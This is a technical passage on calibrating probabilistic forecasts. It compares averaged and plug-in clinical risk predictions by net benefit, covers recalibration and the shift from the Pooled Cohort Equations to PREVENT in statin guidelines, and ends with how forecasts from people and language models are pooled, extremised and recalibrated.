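The decision to treat depends only on the mean of the posterior for the patient's risk. In the earlier calculation, Sam's risk was 1.9% at one standard deviation below the centre of the posterior and 5.4% at one above. If we treat these as two equally likely values and use a threshold of 3.5%, which implies a harm of 0.036 for each unit of benefit, treatment has an expected loss of 0.0166 if the risk is 1.9% and an expected gain of 0.0197 if it is 5.4%. On average, treatment does slightly more good than harm because the mean risk, 3.65%, is above the threshold, even though Sam's plug-in risk of 3.2% is below it.

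The spread does matter if the doctor can learn more before deciding. Sadatsafavi and Riley suggest using it to find patients whose predictions are so uncertain that they need a more definitive test.

The argument supports using the mean of a posterior that correctly describes the uncertainty. It isn't a basis for choosing a prior, or for preferring the normal approximation's mean to the exact posterior mean where the two differ.

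### Net benefit

Net benefit applies the same weights to a whole group. If a model leads doctors to treat everyone at or above the threshold $z$, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\cdot\frac{z}{1-z} ,$$

where true positives are treated people with the event and false positives are treated people without it.

At a 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 578 of the 894 women with ovarian tumours as high risk. Of these, 414 had cancer and 164 did not, so the net benefit is $(414 - 164/9)/894$, or 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of $(434 - 460/9)/894$, or 0.43. Compared with operating on everyone, using the model misses 20 cancers but avoids 296 unnecessary operations, which count as much as 33 necessary ones. The net gain is equivalent to the benefit of operating on about 13 more women with cancer.

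The same calculation for the three forecasts in the 1,000-person example gives the following net benefits per 1,000 people. Treating nobody always scores zero.

| Threshold | Treat everyone | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| 15% | −58.8 | 0 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| 35% | −384.6 | 0 | −15.4 | 0 |

At a treatment threshold of 4%, Forecast B leaves 800 people untreated because it puts their risk at 2.5% instead of 5%. At a threshold of 35%, it leads to treatment for the 200 people with the risk factor, although their true risk is only 30%. At a threshold of 15%, B and C lead to the same decisions, although C's mean squared error is a sixteenth of B's.

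An error changes a decision only if the threshold lies between the predicted risk and the true risk. For Forecast B, those thresholds run from 2.5% to 5% and from 30% to 40%, and its correct total does not change them. For Forecast C, the ranges are much narrower, 5% to 6% and 28% to 30%.

### Averaged and plug-in predictions compared

Sadatsafavi and Riley report a standardised version of net benefit. They take the net benefit of treating everyone or nobody, whichever is higher, subtract it from the model's net benefit, and divide the difference by the event rate. A negative score means doctors would do better to ignore the model. ADNEX would score 0.03 at the 10% threshold.

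The table shows their results for models fitted to 250 heart attack patients. In each cell, the first number is for the plug-in prediction and the second for the posterior mean under the normal approximation.

| Prior | 2% threshold | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | −0.019, 0.022 | 0.192, 0.223 | 0.291, 0.298 |
| Jeffreys | 0.014, 0.021 | 0.216, 0.222 | 0.305, 0.309 |
| Log-F | 0.007, 0.024 | 0.211, 0.233 | 0.304, 0.322 |
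| Gaussian | 0.009, 0.014 | 0.202, 0.210 | 0.290, 0.305 |

The posterior mean did better than the plug-in predictions in all twelve comparisons. The largest gain came with a flat prior at the 2% threshold, where the plug-in predictions were worse than treating everyone. With a death rate of 7%, a gain of 0.040 is equivalent to treating 2.8 more patients who would otherwise die for every 1,000 patients, with no extra unnecessary treatments. Sadatsafavi and Riley estimate that plug-in predictions would need about 520 patients instead of 250 to match the posterior mean. This estimate is approximate because it comes from a curve fitted to a few sample sizes.

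A shrinkage prior delivers most of this gain without averaging. The three shrinkage priors raised the plug-in score at the 2% threshold from −0.019 to between 0.007 and 0.014, an increase equal to 64% to 80% of the improvement from averaging under the flat prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, averaging was equivalent to only 77 additional patients.

The gains also shrank as the samples grew. With a flat prior and the 2% threshold, averaging added 0.013 with 500 patients and 0.003 with 1,000.

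In the synthetic data, Sadatsafavi and Riley set the thresholds at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the true risks. With a flat prior and 2.5 events per predictor, the posterior mean improved the score from −0.036 to −0.014 at the lowest threshold and from 0.046 to 0.058 at the middle one, but lowered it from 0.095 to 0.082 at the highest. The posterior mean lowered the score at the highest threshold under all four priors and at every sample size, though by at most 0.002 with ten events per predictor. At the lowest threshold, every method tested scored below zero with 2.5 events per predictor, so the best policy was to treat everyone.

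All these results are simulations. Sadatsafavi and Riley used records from GUSTO-I, a real trial of heart attack treatments, to calculate what would have followed from different predictions. There appears to be no trial that randomly assigned doctors to use averaged or plug-in predictions and compared their patients' outcomes. The thresholds are also hypothetical, since Sadatsafavi and Riley do not tie them to a specific action. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold doesn't reflect the harms and benefits of a specific action.

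### Better individual risks or a general upward shift

Averaging could improve decisions by making individual risks more accurate. But when events are rare, the normal approximation also raises most predictions, so doctors treat more people. Treating more people could by itself help at a low threshold, where a missed case is far worse than an unnecessary treatment, but would tend to do harm at a high threshold. The synthetic results show this pattern.

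The heart attack results fit it less well. Averaging helped at the 10% threshold under every prior, even though that threshold is above the death rate of 7%. Under the Gaussian prior, it helped three times as much at the 10% threshold as at the 2% threshold. One possible reason is that this prior had pulled the high predictions down too far, and averaging corrected them by raising them.

Ridge regression is a better test because exact averaging with a flat prior on the intercept keeps the predicted total equal to the observed total. Any advantage of exact ridge over plug-in ridge therefore can't come from a higher predicted total in the development data.

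| | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack data, 250 patients: plug-in ridge | 0.008 | 0.194 | 0.283 |
| Heart attack data, 250 patients: exact ridge | 0.014 | 0.213 | 0.299 |
| Synthetic data, 2.5 events per predictor: plug-in ridge | −0.005 | 0.053 | 0.100 |
| Synthetic data, 2.5 events per predictor: exact ridge | −0.006 | 0.057 | 0.105 |

In the heart attack data, exact ridge had an advantage at all three thresholds, and again with 500 and 1,000 patients. In the synthetic data, it had no advantage at the lowest threshold, where approximate averaging had its largest advantage, and a small advantage at the highest, where approximate averaging did worse. The upward shift therefore probably explains much of approximate averaging's effect in the synthetic data, but averaging can apparently improve decisions without that shift.

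The two methods also choose their penalties differently, which complicates the comparison. Plug-in ridge uses the single penalty that predicts best in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Exact ridge averages over all plausible penalties. The Gaussian prior's plug-in predictions help to separate these effects because they come from a ridge model with a single penalty chosen in another way. With 250 heart attack patients, they scored 0.202 and 0.290 at the upper two thresholds, which closes about 40% of the gap between plug-in and exact ridge. Averaging could account for the rest. Sadatsafavi and Riley don't report the simulation error of this comparison, so the smallest differences may be noise.

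A correct total isn't necessary for good decisions either. With 250 heart attack patients, the approximate posterior mean under the log-F prior did better than exact ridge at every threshold, even though approximate averaging distorts the total. In the synthetic data, exact ridge did better at the highest threshold, by 0.105 to 0.095. These comparisons don't include the log-F posterior mean with its intercept refitted to restore the total. Puhr and colleagues found that a similar repair to Firth's method reduced individual errors, so refitting might improve decisions too.

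### Worse squared error, better decisions

With a flat prior and small samples of heart attack patients, the posterior mean had a worse squared error but a better net benefit than the plug-in prediction. This can happen because squared error counts every error by its size, while net benefit counts only errors that put someone on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

For example, in samples where no patient with a heart attack in an "other" location died, the plug-in risk for these patients is close to zero and the approximate posterior mean is near 50%, as explained earlier. If their true risk is 7%, the squared error is about 0.005 for the plug-in prediction and 0.185 for the posterior mean. But they should then be treated at a 2% threshold and not at a 10% threshold, so the plug-in prediction leads to the right decision only at 10%, and the posterior mean only at 2%.

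By a rough calculation, these patients could account for about a third of the gain from averaging at the 2% threshold under a flat prior. They may also partly explain why that gain fell from 0.040 at 2% to 0.007 at 10%. A prediction near 50% for a patient with a 7% risk may lead to the right treatment, but it is not a better estimate of that patient's risk.

Both measures are proper, so the true risks get the best expected score on each. The measures can disagree only about forecasts that are wrong or incomplete. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of an easily curable but potentially fatal disease. Treating every patient at risk is the sensible policy, but it had a worse Brier score than a model that severely underestimated the risk.

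### When a miscalibrated model is worse than none

Hoessly explains when a model is worth using by rewriting net benefit. If $s$ is the share of people the model selects for treatment and $r$ is their event rate, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{s}{1-z}\,(r - z) .$$

The model beats treating nobody only if the event rate among the people it selects is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone only if the event rate among the people it leaves out is below the threshold. ADNEX meets both conditions at a 10% threshold, where 72% of the women it classified as high risk had cancer, compared with 6% of the others. It predicted far too few cancers in total, but it still meets both conditions because it separates women with and without cancer well.

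A moderately calibrated model meets both conditions in expectation, apart from ties. Even Forecast A, which gives everyone 10%, never does worse than the better of the two default policies.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 people per setting and distorted correct predictions in four ways to find out when the conditions fail. At thresholds below the event rate, predictions that were too low overall could make a model worse than treating everyone. At thresholds above the event rate, predictions that were too high overall could make it worse than treating nobody. Predictions that were too extreme could do both, as Forecast B does. Predictions that were too close to the event rate reduced the net benefit but never made a model worse than both defaults.

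Timid predictions are safe in this sense because they are too close to the event rate. If such a model puts a group's risk above a treatment threshold that is higher than the event rate, the group's actual rate is higher still, so treatment is justified. This favours more shrinkage when a researcher is unsure how much to apply, because too much shrinkage toward the event rate loses some of a model's value, while too little can make the model harmful. Methods that pull predictions toward 50% aren't safe in the same way, because raising predicted risks can lead to harmful overtreatment at thresholds above the event rate.

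Van Calster and Vickers also found the pattern in patients. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes, but the operation has no benefit if the nodes contain only benign tissue. A model that predicts benign tissue, fitted to 150 patients in Norway, had a calibration slope of 0.53 among 315 patients in Indiana. At thresholds up to 15%, it was worse than assuming that everyone had benign tissue, and between 65% and 90% it was worse than assuming that nobody did. Recalibration removed the harm, although Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated and tested the model on the same patients.

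Another of their examples is the NICE Framingham model, whose overestimates made it worse than treating nobody at thresholds of about 20% and above.

### Recalibrating for one threshold

If only the threshold matters, a researcher could concentrate on calibrating the predictions there. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) consider all adjustments to a model's predictions that preserve the order of people's risks. They prove that, provided event rates rise with the predictions, an adjusted model has the highest possible net benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the treatment threshold. Miscalibration far from the threshold does not reduce net benefit.

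Standard recalibration fits an intercept and slope to everyone's outcomes. Mishra and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose estimated event rate is near the decision threshold, or searching only among intercepts and slopes that give nearly the highest net benefit. In one simulation, a model underestimated risks near a 30% threshold and overestimated them elsewhere. With 5,000 people for recalibration, the standard method raised the model's standardised net benefit (relative to treating nobody) from 0.430 to 0.455, and the weighted method raised it to 0.503. With 500 people, both methods reached 0.446.

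A forecaster who uses weighted recalibration may have to give up a correct total for better decisions. Standard recalibration makes the predicted total match the observed total in the data used to fit it, but the weighted version balances only the weighted errors, so its total can be wrong. The two goals conflict because a single intercept and slope can't correct the errors at every level of risk. A more flexible correction could give both a correct total and better decisions, but would need more data.

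Mishra and colleagues also tried the methods on 538 Black men from an American cohort study. The Pooled Cohort Equations, then the standard American model of cardiovascular risk, predicted an average 10-year risk of 12.5%, but only 7.1% of the men had an event. At the 7.5% risk threshold for prescribing cholesterol-lowering statins, the original model had a standardised net benefit of 0.18. Standard recalibration corrected the predicted number of events, but the net benefit was 0.17. Weighted recalibration raised it to 0.30. There were only about 38 events, and the 95% interval for the 0.30 ran from 0.01 to 0.58, so the advantage is uncertain.

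The weighted method works for one threshold or a narrow range. If patients weigh harms and benefits differently from one another, the model has to be calibrated over the whole range of thresholds they might choose.

### Replacing the Pooled Cohort Equations

The overestimation affected more than one group. According to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimate current cardiovascular risk by 40% to 80%. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced PREVENT, a set of equations based on data from more than three million adults. PREVENT drops race as a predictor and covers ages 30 to 79 instead of 40 to 75.

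In *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, the new equations reduced the average predicted 10-year risk of 50,123 primary care patients from 7.5% to 3.6%. Among patients not already taking statins, the number eligible for them fell by 78%.

In March 2026, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 guideline, adopting PREVENT and lowering the thresholds. As Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the new guideline recommends drug treatment at a 10-year risk of 5% or more and calls it reasonable from 3% to 5%, after a discussion with the patient. Below 3%, a statin is reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is at least 10% or whose LDL cholesterol is between 160 and 189 mg/dL.

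Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, separated the effects of the new equations and the new thresholds. They used survey data on 24,199 people, who represent about 180 million American adults, and counted everyone who takes a statin or would get a recommendation to take one.

| Change | Effect on the number of adults |
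|---|---|
| PREVENT at the old 7.5% threshold | −10.4 million |
| Lowering the threshold to 5% | +7.4 million |
| Net effect of the stronger recommendation | −3.0 million |
| Net effect when the "reasonable" categories also count | +20.8 million |

Most of the 20.8 million qualify because of their 30-year risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an analysis that put the increase at nearly 25 million, counting only adults who weren't already taking cholesterol-lowering drugs. Neither analysis shows how many people will start treatment or benefit from it.

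The old model's overestimates of risk partly offset the higher treatment threshold used with it. If the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated everyone's risk by 40% to 80%, a predicted risk of 7.5% corresponded to a real risk of about 4% to 5%. Doctors were therefore already treating people near the new 5% threshold, which is why the stronger recommendation changed the total so little.

Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, which includes a pocket version of the guideline, gives two main reasons for the new thresholds. The first is that about as many people would be asked to consider statins with PREVENT at 3% as with the old equations at 5%. That keeps the number of people stable but doesn't show that it is the right number. The second is that in randomised trials, the benefits of statins exceeded the harms when the 10-year event rate was at least 3%. Only the second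 reason fits the threshold argument, which depends on benefits and harms rather than on how many people qualify.

The change also affects groups differently. Diao and colleagues found that the share of Black adults covered by the stronger recommendation fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for all adults. Some of this drop may correct overtreatment, given how much the old equations overestimated risk among the Black men studied by Mishra and colleagues. But Diao and colleagues note that Black adults have higher cardiovascular death rates than White adults and are less likely to get statins when guidelines recommend them, so existing gaps could widen. Which effect is larger depends on how accurate PREVENT is for Black adults, and counts of eligible people don't measure that accuracy.

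PREVENT's predictions may also be too low for people deciding whether to start a statin. In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, a large American cohort study, PREVENT underestimated risk among patients who did not take statins. The older equations were close to the observed risk for most of these patients, although they overestimated it for those at highest risk and for the cohort as a whole. The benefit $B$ in the threshold argument goes to people who would have the event without treatment, so someone making this decision needs to know their risk without a statin. A model that correctly predicts the number of heart attacks and strokes in a population where many people take statins can still underestimate risk without treatment.

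## Pooled forecasts from people and language models

People rarely forecast elections or wars by fitting a formula to past cases with maximum likelihood, and language models don't do so when answering the same questions. Their probabilities are therefore not constrained by a score equation to add up to the number of past events, so both the total and the spread can be wrong. The most common way to improve such forecasts is linear pooling, which means averaging several forecasters' probabilities.

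### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too timid

Suppose two people make forecasts for the 1,000-person example. One can't see the risk factor and gives everyone 10%, as Forecast A does. The other can see it and gives the true risks of 5% and 30%. Both forecasts are moderately calibrated. Their average is 7.5% for the 800 people without the factor and 20% for the 200 with it. The averaged forecast implies 100 events, which is correct, but its two probabilities are too close together.

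Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that something like this always happens. Any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated and not sharp enough. A short calculation shows why. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two calibrated forecasts of an outcome $Y$, with average $\bar{p}$. Calibration implies that $E[Y p_1] = E[p_1^2]$, and likewise for $p_2$, so

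$$E[Y\bar{p}] - E[\bar{p}^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}E[p_1^2] + \tfrac{1}{2}E[p_2^2] - E[\bar{p}^2] = \tfrac{1}{4}E\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big] .$$

The average forecast has the same mean as the outcome, so the left side is the covariance of $Y$ and $\bar{p}$ minus the variance of $\bar{p}$. Dividing by that variance gives the slope from a linear regression of outcomes on the average forecast:

$$\text{slope} = 1 + \frac{E\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big]}{4\,\text{Var}(\bar{p})} .$$

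Any disagreement between the forecasters makes the slope greater than 1. This slope uses probabilities, whereas the calibration slope uses log-odds. In the example, the squared disagreement averages 0.010 and the variance is 0.0025, so the slope is 2. The true risks are twice as far apart as the averaged ones (25 percentage points versus 12.5).

The average forecast is underconfident because the forecasters have different information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives the example of two well-calibrated doctors. One sees only a patient's MRI scan and the other sees only a blood test. Neither finds any sign of illness, and each gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would give a probability above 90%, but the average is still 90%.

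We can work out the better answer if the two results are independent among healthy patients and also among ill ones. Write $\ell_0$ for the log-odds of being healthy before any tests, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ for the doctors' log-odds. The combined log-odds are

$$\ell_0 + (\ell_1 - \ell_0) + (\ell_2 - \ell_0) .$$

If 70% of such patients are healthy, the combined probability is 97%. With $n$ forecasters who each have independent evidence, the correct combined log-odds are $n$ times as far from $\ell_0$ as the average of their log-odds. If they all have the same evidence, the average needs no adjustment. Satopää finds that averaging can work well when forecasters rely on very similar information.

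A posterior mean prediction is also an average, but all the versions of the model it averages are based on the same development data, so there is no private information for averaging to dilute. If the model and prior are right, the posterior mean already uses all the evidence, and making it more extreme would make it worse.

Human forecasters, too, may disagree because of chance errors rather than private information. Forecast B gave 2.5% and 40%, and the earlier sample with the opposite error gave 7.5% and 20%. Their averages, 5% and 30%, equal the true risks. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), averaging can improve calibration when the forecasters are overconfident, although the average may stay overconfident if their forecasts are similar.

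### Extremising and its effect on totals

Extremising is the usual remedy for a timid average. In its simplest form, it multiplies the log-odds by a factor $d$ above 1:

$$\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = d\,\ln\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}} .$$

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) justify moving pooled forecasts away from 50%. First, probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so random errors tend to push an average toward 50%. For example, if the evidence supports 95% and two forecasters err by 1.5 in log-odds in opposite directions, they say 81% and 99%, which average 90%. Taking the median of many forecasts avoids this, and averaging the log-odds arguably does too. Second, forecasters who know their information is incomplete stay closer to 50%, without allowing for what the others know. This affects medians and averaged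 log-odds as well.

Multiplying the log-odds by a factor above 1 moves every prediction away from 50%, so it lowers the sum of the predictions when most are below 50%. The table applies a factor of 1.5 to pooled forecasts of 7.5% and 20%, first away from 50% and then away from the overall event rate of 10%. The last row uses a fitted intercept and slope.

| | 800 people without the factor | 200 people with it | Events implied | Mean squared error |
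|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled forecast | 7.5% | 20% | 100 | 0.0025 |
| Factor of 1.5, away from 50% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 40 | 0.0077 |
| Factor of 1.5, away from 10% | 6.5% | 27.3% | 106 | 0.0003 |
| Slope 1.86, intercept 1.73 | 5% | 30% | 100 | 0 |

Extremising away from 50% removes more than half of the expected events and triples the squared error. The formula lowers the 20% forecast, which should go up because these people's true risk is 30%. The same mistake can happen with the two doctors. If 95% of such patients are healthy, a 90% forecast of health is evidence of illness, and two independent forecasts of 90% should lower the probability of health to 81%.

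In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues define extremising as moving a forecast away from a reference value, such as the forecasters' shared prior. For probabilities, they apply Platt scaling to the average forecast, using past questions with known outcomes, and add a term that can give more weight to a dissenting minority if such minorities have been right in the past. The fitted intercept makes the forecast probabilities for those past questions add up to the number of events that happened. A forecaster who wants to make forecasts more extreme should therefore fit the intercept along with the slope.

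The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* proposes using the historical frequency of "yes" outcomes as the reference value and reports good results on questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. It also warns that the extremizing factor is an extra number for analysts to tune, which can make a method look better on old questions than it will be on new ones.

### Are the errors in the total or in the spread?

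Satopää cites earlier studies that found good calibration among meteorologists, bookmakers, experienced bridge players and economic forecasters. Evidence on forecasts of world events is more mixed, and much of the recent work compares people with language models.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built a system in which several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently. They report that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when the evidence supports 85%. They tested corrections on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws yes/no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Averaging ten runs gave a Brier score of 0.1140. Multiplying the log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, lowered the score to 0.1076. Parameters fitted to a different set of questions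 lowered it only to 0.1104.

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Alur and colleagues found that a factor of 1.72 gave the best score for superforecasters' predictions on the benchmark, so these also seemed too close to 50%. But a factor without an intercept can't separate an error in the spread from an error in the total. If someone gave every question a probability of 20% and only 10% of the events happened, the best factor would be 1.58, although the only error is in the total.

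At least part of the AIA system's error was that its forecasts were too close to 50%. The correction improved the score most for forecasts between 60% and 80%, which it raises, and next most for those between 20% and 40%, which it lowers. If the system had merely predicted too many events, only the lowering would have improved the score.

The same factor can also make forecasts less accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with access to news on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. Multiplying its log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$ worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%. The results may differ because Alur and colleagues extremised an average of ten runs, whereas Yuan and colleagues extremised a single run. Random variation makes single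 runs too extreme, much as overfitting does, and this may offset a model's tendency to hedge. The two studies also used different questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

Two-parameter recalibration has also had uneven effects. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found no clear overall gain from Platt scaling in a forecasting system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling improved accuracy by 1.48 points on a 100-point scale when the model couldn't see the crowd's forecast, and by 0.72 when it could. A separate intercept for each source of questions increased these gains to 1.80 and 0.98. Errors in the totals for particular sources therefore seem to have been a small part of the problem.

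The gains were much larger in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which tested seven models. For the four without special training, Platt scaling reduced the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 and barely changed how well the models ranked the cases. If the whole reduction came from better calibration, these models' original probabilities typically differed from the event rates by at least 28 to 32 percentage points (the square roots of those reductions). For the three trained models, the score fell by at most 0.007. The Brier score and the study's calibration measure both combine errors in the total with errors in the spread, so neither shows which was larger.

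*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged seven model versions' probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and found no consistent error of either kind. The calibration curves roughly followed the diagonal, with deviations in several ranges. The three probabilities for each match must add up to 1, so the total over all outcomes is automatically correct, but the predicted number of draws, for example, could still be wrong.

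### Probabilities that must add up to one

If exactly one of a set of events must happen, their probabilities should add up to 1, but language models often break this rule when they answer the questions separately. Yuan and colleagues generated sets of questions about such events. The mean squared error of the sets' totals was 0.224, so the totals typically differed from 1 by about 0.47. Extremising increased the errors in such totals, including those for pairs of opposite events, by 28%.

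Here the correct total is known in advance, so the forecaster can replace the forecasts with the nearest set of probabilities that adds up to 1. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the forecasts are 50%, 50% and 30%. Subtracting ten points from each forecast gives 40%, 40% and 20%. The sum of squared errors falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but the first forecast, which was right, is now ten points too low. This adjustment can never increase the sum of squared errors against the true probabilities, because they also add up to 1, but it can make an individual forecast worse.

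In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. A language model trained to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them improved it by 9.3% and removed about 90% of the squared error in the sets' totals, so the individual probabilities and the totals improved together. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain in accuracy depended on information that the probabilities alone don't contain.

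### Adding a weaker forecaster

Private information also explains why a pool can benefit from a forecaster who is less accurate than the rest. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They recalibrated these forecasts using only outcomes known at the time. The best of four language models, which could not search for news, had a Brier score 25% worse than the recalibrated forecasts. Combining the two still improved on the recalibrated forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

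If $g$ is the existing forecast, $f$ the language model's and $y$ the outcome, the best combination of the form $g + \lambda(f-g)$ has

$$\lambda = -\frac{E[(f-g)(g-y)]}{E[(f-g)^2]} .$$

The model's weight is positive if the model tends to be higher than the existing forecast when that forecast is too low, and lower when it is too high. The model's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the weight is positive. Tiwari and colleagues found that the benefit fell by about half when the model saw the existing forecast before answering. The models also made larger corrections in thinly traded markets and small crowds, as expected if large crowds already have most of the relevant information.

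### Judging one forecaster from few questions

Each source in that study needed its own weights, but some had few resolved questions. Tiwari and colleagues therefore shrank each source's weights toward those fitted to all sources together. For a source with 50 questions, the two sets of weights had equal influence. Developers of risk models also use shrinkage to reduce overfitting.

Someone who wants to evaluate a single forecaster has the same problem. If a person gives 20 events a probability of 70% and is perfectly calibrated, chance alone can easily produce anything from 10 to 18 events, or 50% to 90%. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *BRcal*, calculate the probability that a forecaster is calibrated by comparing the original forecasts with a version whose log-odds they shift and rescale to fit the outcomes. If both possibilities are equally plausible beforehand, the approximation they use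 is

$$\Pr(\text{calibrated}) \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}/n} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $\Delta$ is the improvement in the log-likelihood from recalibration. Consider a forecaster who says 60% when the true probability is 70%, and 40% when it is 30%. With 50 questions, $\Delta$ averages about 2.1, which gives an 86% probability that this forecaster is calibrated, although every forecast is off by ten points. With 500 questions, $\Delta$ averages about 11.8 and the probability falls below 1%.

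Comparing two forecasters is also hard, because some questions are much easier than others. Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance, and therefore compared systems only on questions that both had answered. Even so, 200 market questions were too few to distinguish two systems that scored 83.8 and 82.0. In a live test on 64 markets, Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.100 and the market prices had 0.111, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

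When few outcomes are known, the total of the forecasts is easier to correct than their spread, provided there is good evidence about the base rate. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) describes such a correction for weekly forecasts of the Nasdaq-100 stock index. The correction shifts every forecast's log-odds by the same amount, so that their average matches the log-odds of the long-run event rate, which comes mostly from 35 years of index history. The shift needs only four earlier forecasts, whereas the researchers waited for 26 known outcomes before using Platt scaling on the same model. But the shift doesn't change the differences in log-odds between forecasts, so it can't correct a forecaster who is too timid or too extreme.
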